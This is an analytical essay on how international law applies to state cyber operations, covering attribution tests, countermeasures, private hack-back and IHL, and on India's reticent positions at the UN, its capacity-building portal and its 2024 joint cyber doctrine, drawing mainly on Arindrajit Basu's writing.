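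Under due diligence, a host state is responsible for its own inaction, so there is no need to prove that it controlled the attackers. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. When hackers operate from a state's territory, the duty requires the state to make its best efforts to stop them, but not to succeed. Opinio Juris' *Unpacking Cyber Due Diligence in Practice* (2023) raises the problem of proving a breach when countries' capabilities differ so much. The host state is also responsible only for failing to act, not for the attack itself.

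Basu considered effective control too strict for cyber attacks. He favoured the "control and capabilities" test that Peter Stockburger proposed at a 2017 conference on cyber conflict, which weighs seven factors:

- the relationship between the group and the state
- the state's influence over the group
- the group's methods
- the motives of those involved
- whether they use similar code
- the group's technical capabilities
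- its location

Stockburger argued that governments already reason this way. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, it cited similar code, shared infrastructure, internet addresses and tools from an earlier attack on South Korea.

Only the relationship and the state's influence bear directly on control. The other factors are mainly evidence of who the attackers were. In the Centre for Communication Governance's *Cyberattacks*, which summarises a 2020 article, Sharngan Aravindakshan warns against confusing the standard of proof, which sets how much evidence a court needs, with the rule of attribution, which sets how much control makes a state responsible. Suppose investigators prove that a gang in country A used code written by A's intelligence service. The gang may have followed orders or stolen the code. Location and similar code cannot show which happened,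 yet under Stockburger's test they could help to make A responsible in both cases.

His examples do not establish a new rule of customary international law either. One is a 2013 report by Mandiant, a private company, on Chinese hacking, and another is the US criminal charges against seven Iranians. States rarely invoke international law when they accuse each other of malicious cyber activity, as Hollis observed, so their accusations are poor evidence of what they think the legal test is.

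Aravindakshan concluded that circumstantial evidence is currently the most viable way to prove state responsibility. A court could therefore infer control from code, motive and timing under the existing rule, which would achieve much of what Basu wanted without a new test. Basu's *International Cyber Incidents*, a 2024 brief for the Observer Research Foundation written after he left CIS, lists legal and political attribution as distinct options.

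### An independent investigator

The 2018 paper also urged governments to publish their evidence and admit its limits. Outsiders could then check the findings, and adversaries would learn what a state could detect. As a longer-term step, Basu pointed to a 2017 proposal from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, for a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. International experts would investigate major incidents at the victim's request and publish their methods and results. RAND wanted to exclude governments because they keep intelligence secret, would try to shape the findings and would influence which incidents the experts examined.

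Such a body would partly answer Cuba's objection that nobody impartial can establish who was responsible for a cyberattack. It would be better at tracing attackers than at proving state control. Hackers often work through chains of hijacked computers in several countries, and independent experts could follow these chains and compare code. Evidence that a ministry gave an order usually comes from intercepted messages or informers, and intelligence agencies are unlikely to share it.

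Basu suggested that the consortium might also inspect countries' networks regularly, but inspectors would need governments' permission, which would make it hard for the consortium to stay independent of them. In his October 2019 essay, he hoped the new CyberPeace Institute, a non-governmental body, might help improve attribution standards.

### Countermeasures and the duty to warn

Few cyber operations are armed attacks, so victim states will consider countermeasures more often than self-defence. If an agency of country A keeps deleting data from B's tax office, B might disable the servers in A that control the operation, or suspend payments that it owes A under a treaty. Expelling A's diplomats would be a retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act that needs no special justification.

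The Articles on State Responsibility impose these main conditions on countermeasures:

- The target must be a state that is responsible for a wrongful act.
- The aim must be to make it comply with the law, not to punish it.
- The measures must be temporary, proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, the ban on reprisals against protected people, or the most basic rules of international law.
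- The victim must first call on the other state to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate.
- It must stop once the wrongful act has ceased.

Governments often cannot tell whether the first condition is met, because they disagree about when interference becomes coercive and therefore unlawful. Basu cited Schmitt's view that this uncertainty kept the United States from taking countermeasures after Russian hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee's systems. Oona Hathaway, an American law professor, warned against a broad right to countermeasures because the line between interference and force is blurred and governments might retaliate against foreign funding of non-governmental organisations. Basu replied that too narrow a right would leave victims defenceless, and wanted states to define unlawful interference more clearly.

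When hackers act without a state behind them, the victim may take countermeasures only if the host government has breached its duty of due diligence. In *Malicious Cyber Operations*, Schweighofer, Brunner and Zanol (2020) consider necessity as another legal basis for hacking back. The victim can invoke necessity even if no state is responsible, but only when a grave and imminent danger threatens an essential interest.

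The duty to warn is hard to apply in cyberspace because a warned adversary can move its servers or repair the flaw. Wright said in 2018 that the UK need not always give notice when it responds to a covert intrusion, if secrecy is necessary and proportionate. Israel took a similar view in 2020. Basu concluded that the British position was inconsistent with Article 52, but he did not mention the article's exception for urgent measures. The exception lets a victim state take such measures without notice or an offer to negotiate when they are necessary to preserve its rights, but it must still call on the responsible state to comply.

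The exception only partly resolves the disagreement. It would help a state that has to shut down a server in the middle of an attack, but the British argument is based on protecting sensitive capabilities, so that argument could also cover an operation planned for weeks later. In that case, secrecy undermines the purpose of a countermeasure, because a government that does not know who disrupted its systems, or why, cannot know what it must stop doing.

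### Private active defence

Some companies want to respond to cyber attacks themselves. "Active defence" has no settled definition, but its most controversial form is hacking back, which means breaking into the attacker's computers to recover data or disable the machines. Basu examined a bill in the US Congress that would have allowed victims to take some of these measures under FBI supervision.

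In the Carnegie Endowment's *Private Sector Cyber Defense* (2017), Wyatt Hoffman and Ariel Levite argued that governments concentrate on their own systems and national infrastructure and have little capacity left to protect anyone else. They thought active defence was risky but could be beneficial under agreed principles and industry models. Lucas Kello, on whom Basu also relied, saw advantages in private expertise and in letting governments deny involvement, but warned of harm to innocent third parties and faster escalation. Government deniability would undermine the open attribution that Basu wanted.

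International law leaves little room for hacking back. Couzigou (2020), in *Hacking-Back by Private Companies and the Rule of Law*, found that companies have no right to it, and would permit it only to a few licensed firms under state supervision. Close supervision could make the state responsible for the firm's acts, which would then have to meet the conditions for countermeasures. If the state does nothing while firms attack foreign networks, it may breach its duty of due diligence.

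Basu also reported Jan Messerschmidt's solution, in which the victim state suspends that duty as a countermeasure. This works only against the state responsible for the original attack. If the attackers went through a hospital's computers in a third country, that country has done nothing wrong, and a firm that damages the computers cannot use the countermeasure as a defence.

### Humanitarian law below the threshold of force

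CIS also looked for rules to restrain attackers when an operation is too minor to trigger self-defence. In the 2019 essay, Basu argued that IHL does not require force of a particular intensity, so its principles should serve as "red lines" to protect civilians. CIS made the same argument in its 2020 comments to the OEWG.

He was right that IHL does not depend on the Article 51 threshold, but it does require an armed conflict. Even brief fighting between two states' armed forces generally qualifies, although fighting with a rebel group must reach a certain intensity. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *IHL and Cyber Operations during Armed Conflicts* describes IHL as limiting cyber operations "during armed conflicts". Most governments in the OEWG discussions made the same link, according to Digital Watch's *International law*. During an armed conflict, IHL covers even minor cyber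 operations connected with the fighting. It does not ordinarily cover a state that locks a foreign hospital's records in peacetime. Lawyers still disagree about whether a cyber operation that breaks nothing can start an armed conflict.

States could agree to apply the IHL principles in peacetime. The protection of hospitals would transfer well, but proportionality would not. IHL tolerates incidental harm to civilians if it is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In peacetime a state has no lawful military advantage to weigh against that harm, so applying the principle might excuse harm that the ordinary rules on sovereignty, intervention and human rights forbid. That would lend some support to Cuba's fear that applying IHL legitimises military conduct. The UN norm on critical infrastructure is voluntary, but it is a better starting point for peacetime red lines.

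### States' positions in 2025 and 2026

In 2020, Seminar's *The legal contours of India's 'sovereign cyberspace'* counted seven comprehensive national statements on how international law applies in cyberspace. Fifteen of the 25 members of the last Group of Governmental Experts contributed to a United Nations compendium in 2021. The EU counted over 100 states in 2026, but that figure includes states that have only joined a regional text, such as the one the African Union adopted for its 55 members in 2024. It therefore overstates how many governments have worked through each rule themselves.

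States agree most widely on the UN Charter's rules on force. In 2021 only a few states disputed that self-defence, international humanitarian law (IHL) and countermeasures apply online, but the dispute over IHL continued at the UN in July 2026. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* lists 12 states that accept due diligence as a legal duty, including Australia, Germany and Japan. The EU's 2026 statement supported that view, though other governments regard due diligence as only a voluntary norm.

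On attribution, states have not moved towards Stockburger's approach. Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway expressly follow the effective control test, and the ICRC follows the overall control test, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 11*. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's expert paper *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) still organises the subject around state organs, the exercise of governmental authority, and instructions, direction or control. Basu's complaint that these rules are too strict has held up better than his remedy. In March 2026, the British research institute Chatham House found "important limitations" in international law's ability to constrain and punish cyber proxies.

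## India's positions and the explanations for them

India accepts that international law applies in cyberspace but has published little about what it thinks the law allows there. While at CIS, Basu urged the government to set out its legal views. After leaving, he tried to explain why it had not.

### India's record at the UN

India sat on five of the first six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), the last of which met from 2019 to 2021. Because membership rotated, it missed the group that agreed on the eleven norms in 2015. Even when it had a seat, India said little in public about its views. In *India's Role in Global Cyber Policy Formulation*, Basu (2019) counted only two broad statements to the General Assembly, which he called unoriginal. At the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) in September 2019, India mostly repeated points that other states had made.

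In November 2018 India voted for both the Russian resolution that set up the OEWG and the American one that set up another GGE. Basu and Hickok, in *Cyberspace and External Affairs*, called this "a well thought out vote" that left India free to build on either approach. But the choice was common, as the memorandum's lists of opponents and abstainers imply that as many as 85 states supported both. The General Assembly's First Committee passed the Russian text by 109 votes to 45, with 16 abstentions, and the American text by 139 to 11, with 18 abstentions, so India's vote decided neither result.

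Indian officials have discussed the law itself only in general terms. In 2016 Arvind Gupta, then deputy national security adviser, acknowledged a growing recognition that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace. He called the debate on whether states may intervene in other countries' networks "inconclusive", according to Devanny and Laudrain's *Interpreting India's Cyber Statecraft* (2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. At the UN, India has acknowledged both camps' views on whether existing law is adequate. On sovereignty it has only affirmed what other states already agree on, although Indian politicians argue forcefully at home for "data sovereignty", the right to govern data generated in the country.

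India was more specific in February 2026, at a consultation in Geneva on international humanitarian law (IHL). Its delegate said that IHL applies to all means and methods of warfare, including ICTs, and that attacks on hospitals, water systems and energy grids undermine its foundations (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, *Statement by India*, 2026). Cuba, by contrast, objects to applying IHL automatically. But the Indian delegate also opposed "any expansion of current legal obligations" and left the difficult points open, saying only that attribution, distinction, proportionality and precautions raise practical questions. India does not appear to have published a full national position, which would settle some of these questions, such as whether wiping a hospital's records counts as an attack if the computers still work.

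India has done much more on practical cooperation. In 2022 it proposed a Global Cyber Security Cooperation Portal, a UN website where governments could find documents, training courses and a calendar of events. States included the portal in the OEWG's final package in July 2025, and India called it a milestone for developing countries, according to Digital Watch. The states agreed to build the portal in stages but left funding for capacity-building unresolved (Digital Watch, *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*).

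A year later, on 24 July 2026, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, told the Global Mechanism that India would pay the full cost of setting up and running the portal, according to CADE's *India to fund UN portal to strengthen global ICT security capacity-building* (2026). India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, will advise on building and testing it. Harish also said that over five years India had funded nearly 50,000 training places, in cybersecurity and many other subjects, for professionals from developing countries.

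### The case for stating a legal position

In their 2018 memorandum for India's foreign ministry, Basu and Hickok argued that a country which stays out of rule-making may later have to accept rules it did not shape, and gave the Budapest Convention as an example. The example is weak because India never joined the convention and has no obligations under it. They also thought that leading the rule-making would raise India's standing in other negotiations and give developing countries a voice of their own. India had taken this role before, in the talks on the law of the sea, outer space and nuclear non-proliferation.

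Their main recommendations were these:

- The foreign and defence ministries should each write a cyber strategy, and a new national strategy should tie the two together.
- India should take cyber norms to the UN committees on economic and social affairs, so that the debate covers access to digital services as well as security.
- It should ask for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental law under which richer countries carry more of the burden.
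- It should publish its position on how international law applies.
- It should consider proposing a convention.

Basu and Hickok wanted to apply the principle of differentiated responsibilities to due diligence. Due diligence already requires only reasonable efforts, so the principle would add most if it obliged richer states to provide help. India now offers such help voluntarily through the portal.

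Basu and Hickok cited Brian Egan, a former US State Department legal adviser, who warned that states that stay silent about their legal views may misread one another and escalate a dispute. At the time, only the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom had explained their views in any detail. Basu and Hickok thought an Indian statement could lead to less Western-centred readings of the law.

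A year later, Basu gave two reasons for India to publish a statement on self-defence, countermeasures and IHL. It would help deter adversaries by showing them what India was prepared to do, and it would help India turn its economic and demographic weight into leadership.

The argument about deterrence is only partly convincing. Pakistan or China can learn from a legal paper which acts India would regard as grounds for a response, but not whether India could identify the attacker or would carry out the threat. They can also learn how far they can go without provoking a response. Publishing a position would constrain India's own agencies too. If India declared that planting malware in a foreign power grid was unlawful, any adversary that found Indian malware in its own grid would quote the declaration. Egan's point about misunderstanding is stronger for a country that has border disputes with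 two nuclear-armed neighbours.

India has largely missed the chance to lead by publishing early. The African Union has adopted a common position, and Basu noted in 2024 that Brazil and Pakistan had given official views on how existing law applies. India could still publish a more detailed position than theirs, but it would not be the first major statement from outside the West.

### Why India has held back

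In *Ideological Agnosticism and Selective Engagement*, Basu (2024), by then a doctoral candidate at Leiden University, tried to explain the silence he had earlier criticised. He used three factors from Karthik Nachiappan, who argues that India's conduct in each international forum depends on its strategic interests, the capacity and cohesion of its bureaucracy, and pressure from companies, civil society and other groups.

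Cybersecurity matters greatly to India, but Basu thought that non-binding UN norms were unlikely to improve its defences or restrain its adversaries. India therefore put its effort into bilateral agreements and small coalitions, such as the Quad (with Australia, Japan and the United States) and the Counter Ransomware Initiative. Since the UN talks had low priority, ministries made little effort to agree on a common position. Advocacy groups concentrated on domestic laws that would soon affect people's rights, and companies focused on telecommunications and data protection rules. The press mostly ignored the talks.

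By contrast, India took a clear position on digital trade. At the G20 summit in Osaka in 2019, it refused to sign a declaration that started talks on e-commerce rules among 78 signatories. Its foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, said that negotiations on data transfers belonged inside the WTO, where emerging economies would have a say. Several ministries and the Prime Minister's Office defended the same policy at home and abroad. Basu's explanation for this clarity was that WTO outcomes are legally binding and have immediate effects, so everyone concerned tried to influence India's position.

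The comparison with trade talks shows that India can speak plainly when it wants to. But trade talks differ from the cyber talks in legal force, the money at stake and the amount of lobbying, so the comparison can't show which factor matters most. The factors also overlap. In Basu's account, ministries failed to coordinate because the subject had low priority, and other groups stayed away because they had more urgent business. His explanation therefore depends mainly on strategic interest.

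India may also be silent because it benefits from not stating a legal position. Devanny and Laudrain point out that agencies under the prime minister control the most sensitive cyber operations, which limits what diplomats can do. Senior officials have disagreed in public about whether India should want more binding constraints. Gupta remarked in 2016 that states might be secretly developing cyber weapons while they discussed norms, and Devanny and Laudrain see this as a possible clue to India's own reluctance. India has also stayed out of the American and the British-French initiatives on commercial spyware. A few more lawyers in the foreign ministry might produce a legal position if the cause is low priority, but they would make little difference if the security agencies want to keep their freedom of action.

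Basu saw an advantage in this flexibility. When India restricted Chinese companies' role in its 5G trials after the deadly 2020 border clash in the Galwan Valley, it could decide on economic and security grounds without contradicting any ideological commitment. But this was a decision about suppliers, and a published view on self-defence or countermeasures would not have prevented it.

The 2024 essay weakens the earlier argument about leadership. Basu now thought that India saw leadership as exporting models that worked at home. His example was "digital public infrastructure", the state-backed systems for identity, payments and other services that India promoted during its G20 presidency. The portal also fits this pattern. He conceded that India was giving up a chance to shape the rules, but no longer presented this as an obvious mistake.

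The advice to publish a legal position is easier to defend. Basu had explained why the government ignored it, but that does not make the advice wrong, and a national position can be useful even if the UN agrees on nothing. In November 2024 he repeated the recommendation on narrower grounds, saying that India must explain its view of the law before it accuses another state of breaking it.

### Capabilities and military doctrine

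Basu (2022), in *India's International Cyber Operations*, looked for public evidence of what India can do in foreign networks and when it would act. He wrote the study for UNIDIR while he was a non-resident fellow at CIS. It describes four groups of institutions:

- the Ministry of Defence, whose Defence Cyber Agency draws about 1,000 people from the three armed services
- the Prime Minister's Office, which oversees the technical intelligence agency NTRO
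- the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which includes CERT-In and deals with defence and warning
- the Ministry of External Affairs, which conducts cyber diplomacy

Evidence of India's offensive cyber capability was limited. A former national security adviser had written that the country had "considerable" capacity for cyber sabotage, and in 2019 a minister told parliament that cyber operations had enough money. Security companies traced some espionage groups to India, but the link to the state remained unproven. Kaspersky, for instance, found signs that a group called Dropping Elephant worked from India but no solid proof that a government was involved.

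Basu also found no public doctrine that set out India's aims and limits. He pieced together India's thinking from the separate services' documents. The air force wrote in 2012 that offensive cyber warfare could serve both military and non-military operations, and the army described cyberspace in its 2018 doctrine as a "key battle winning factor". A navy strategy paper listed a 2013 cyber doctrine in its bibliography, but the navy had not published that doctrine.

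The armed forces have since filled part of this gap. They issued a Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations in June 2024, but ThePrint reported at the time that its details were still secret. The Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, released a declassified version online in August 2025, according to The Tribune's *CDS releases declassified joint doctrines on cyberspace, amphibious operations*.

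The doctrine covers deterrence both by strong defences and by the threat of punishment. According to *Operation Sindoor at One* (Patil, 2026), it allows India to use cyber operations to deceive, degrade, disrupt or destroy, and to do so in response to any hostile action against its sovereignty, including one that does not involve computers. Patil, who directs a security programme at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, still considers this posture reactive. It is more cautious than the pre-emptive "Cold Start" approach that Basu suggested for cyberspace in 2018.

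This wording makes India's lack of a stated legal position more important. Many hostile acts against a country's sovereignty fall far short of an armed attack, the threshold for self-defence. Other governments cannot tell whether India claims a right to respond to such acts with force or would limit itself to countermeasures. Srinath's *Review of India's Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* notes that the doctrine acknowledges the lack of international agreement on definitions and treaties but offers limited guidance on the problem. Gowri R (2025) is more favourable in *Cyber Frontier*, and sees the doctrine as aligning military planning with international cyber norms.

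The doctrine does not cover civilian critical infrastructure, which the National Cyber Security Strategy was meant to cover. The government had planned to release the strategy in March 2020, but Patil was still waiting for it in May 2026. The ministries also seem poorly coordinated. Six months after the doctrine went online, India's delegate in Geneva said that India had not adopted a dedicated military cyber doctrine "in the public domain". The delegate may have meant something narrower, but the remark fits Basu's account that the government makes little effort to match its statements abroad to its policy at home.

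### Naming attackers in public

As of Basu's 2024 brief on attribution for the Observer Research Foundation, India had never publicly blamed a particular state or group for a particular international cyber attack. The closest it had come was a 2018 report by CERT-In, which traced 35 per cent of attacks on official Indian websites to China and 17 per cent to the United States. Tracing traffic to a country does not establish who was behind it. In 2022, after ransomware disrupted AIIMS, a leading hospital in Delhi, a minister called the attack a conspiracy by significant forces but did not identify them.

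Basu also mentioned the government's denial that China was responsible for the 2020 power cut in Mumbai. He took findings by the American company Recorded Future to suggest that China was behind it, which overstates the company's evidence. Recorded Future found malware in India's electricity network from a group it linked to China but, as Devanny and Laudrain point out, could not establish that the malware had caused the power cut. An Indian inquiry suggested equipment failure instead.

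Basu thought naming an attacker could expose its methods, forcing it to develop new ones, and help network owners repair their defences. Naming could also strengthen a norm if the government stated which norm the attacker had broken. He was less confident that it would deter attacks, because most analysts think naming achieves little without sanctions or some other penalty. He offered India four options, which it could combine.

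| Option | When it suits | Who would speak | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | The suspects are private people and the evidence meets Indian criminal standards | An investigating agency | Does not by itself hold a state responsible |
| Legal attribution to a state | The evidence meets international legal standards, especially if India is considering countermeasures | The National Cyber Security Coordinator with the foreign ministry | India must first publish its view of the law |
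| Political attribution | The evidence points to a state but may not support a legal claim | Ministers | The accused state may retaliate |
| Reliance on others | The evidence is weak or an accusation too risky | A company or research group, whose report India acknowledges without confirming | Works only if someone else investigates |

Basu's legal view had also become more conventional. In 2018 he had favoured replacing the effective control test for state responsibility, but in the brief he called the law of attribution "relatively well-settled" and used effective control as the standard.

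Six months later, an Indian agency blamed Pakistan for cyber attacks that accompanied a military crisis. After gunmen killed tourists at Pahalgam in Kashmir in April 2025, India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-held territory in Operation Sindoor. Maharashtra Cyber, an agency of the Maharashtra state government, said that attackers had routed many of the cyber attacks through Bangladesh, Morocco and Indonesia. It counted 1.5 million attacks, of which only 150 succeeded. Patil also reports the agency's estimate of 10 million intrusions but doesn't explain how the two totals relate.

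Patil called the accusation significant and hoped it would begin a change of policy, but it is a limited precedent. It came from a state agency, whereas Basu wanted ministers or national officials to speak after the relevant bodies had agreed. India and Pakistan were also already exchanging fire, so blaming Pakistan for cyber attacks added little risk. Accusing China in peacetime would be much harder.

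The crisis also showed why it is in India's interest to have a view on state responsibility. Indian hacking groups attacked Pakistani targets, including the Army Welfare Trust. Patil describes this as India punishing Pakistan, but he does not show that the government directed the groups. Under the effective control test, India would be responsible for the attacks only if it had directed the groups.

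### Is India a "digital decider"?

In 2019 Basu called India a key "digital decider", a country whose choices could help settle whether the internet remains open or comes under tighter state control. He based this on the size of India's population and economy, which gives it leverage over multinational technology companies. India can use that leverage in disputes over where companies store data, but not as easily in the UN talks on state conduct. Its vote did not change the outcome of either of the two 2018 resolutions, and it cannot determine the result by choosing a side in a forum that decides by consensus.

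Devanny and Laudrain see a government that pursues economic growth, less dependence on China and freedom of action, and joins in cyber diplomacy where it serves these aims. They reject the idea that India stands between two camps and must eventually choose. By 2024 Basu had reached a similar view, calling the search for India's doctrinal position on cyberspace "a futile quest". CyberPeace's *Where Does India Stand in the UN's New Cyber Order?* still treats the UN forum as a place where India balances between powers, given its closer ties to Western democracies and its rivalry with China and Pakistan.

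Outside observers disagree about whether India has been passive. Some scholars whom Devanny and Laudrain cite credit India with two decades of steady engagement and with successfully promoting the OEWG as a more representative forum than the GGE. Others find little of substance in its record. IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* describes "only modest progress" in India's cyber policy and doctrine, although it predates the joint doctrine.

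Much of the disagreement comes from judging different kinds of work. On the content of international law, Basu's 2019 complaint remains largely justified, despite the Geneva statement on IHL. On capacity-building, India proposed a portal, won agreement to it over three years of talks and then offered to pay for it. The portal is close to the "development dimension" that he and Hickok recommended in 2018, though much narrower. It can help small states train staff and find documents, but neither they nor India's neighbours can learn from it what India considers a lawful response to an attack.
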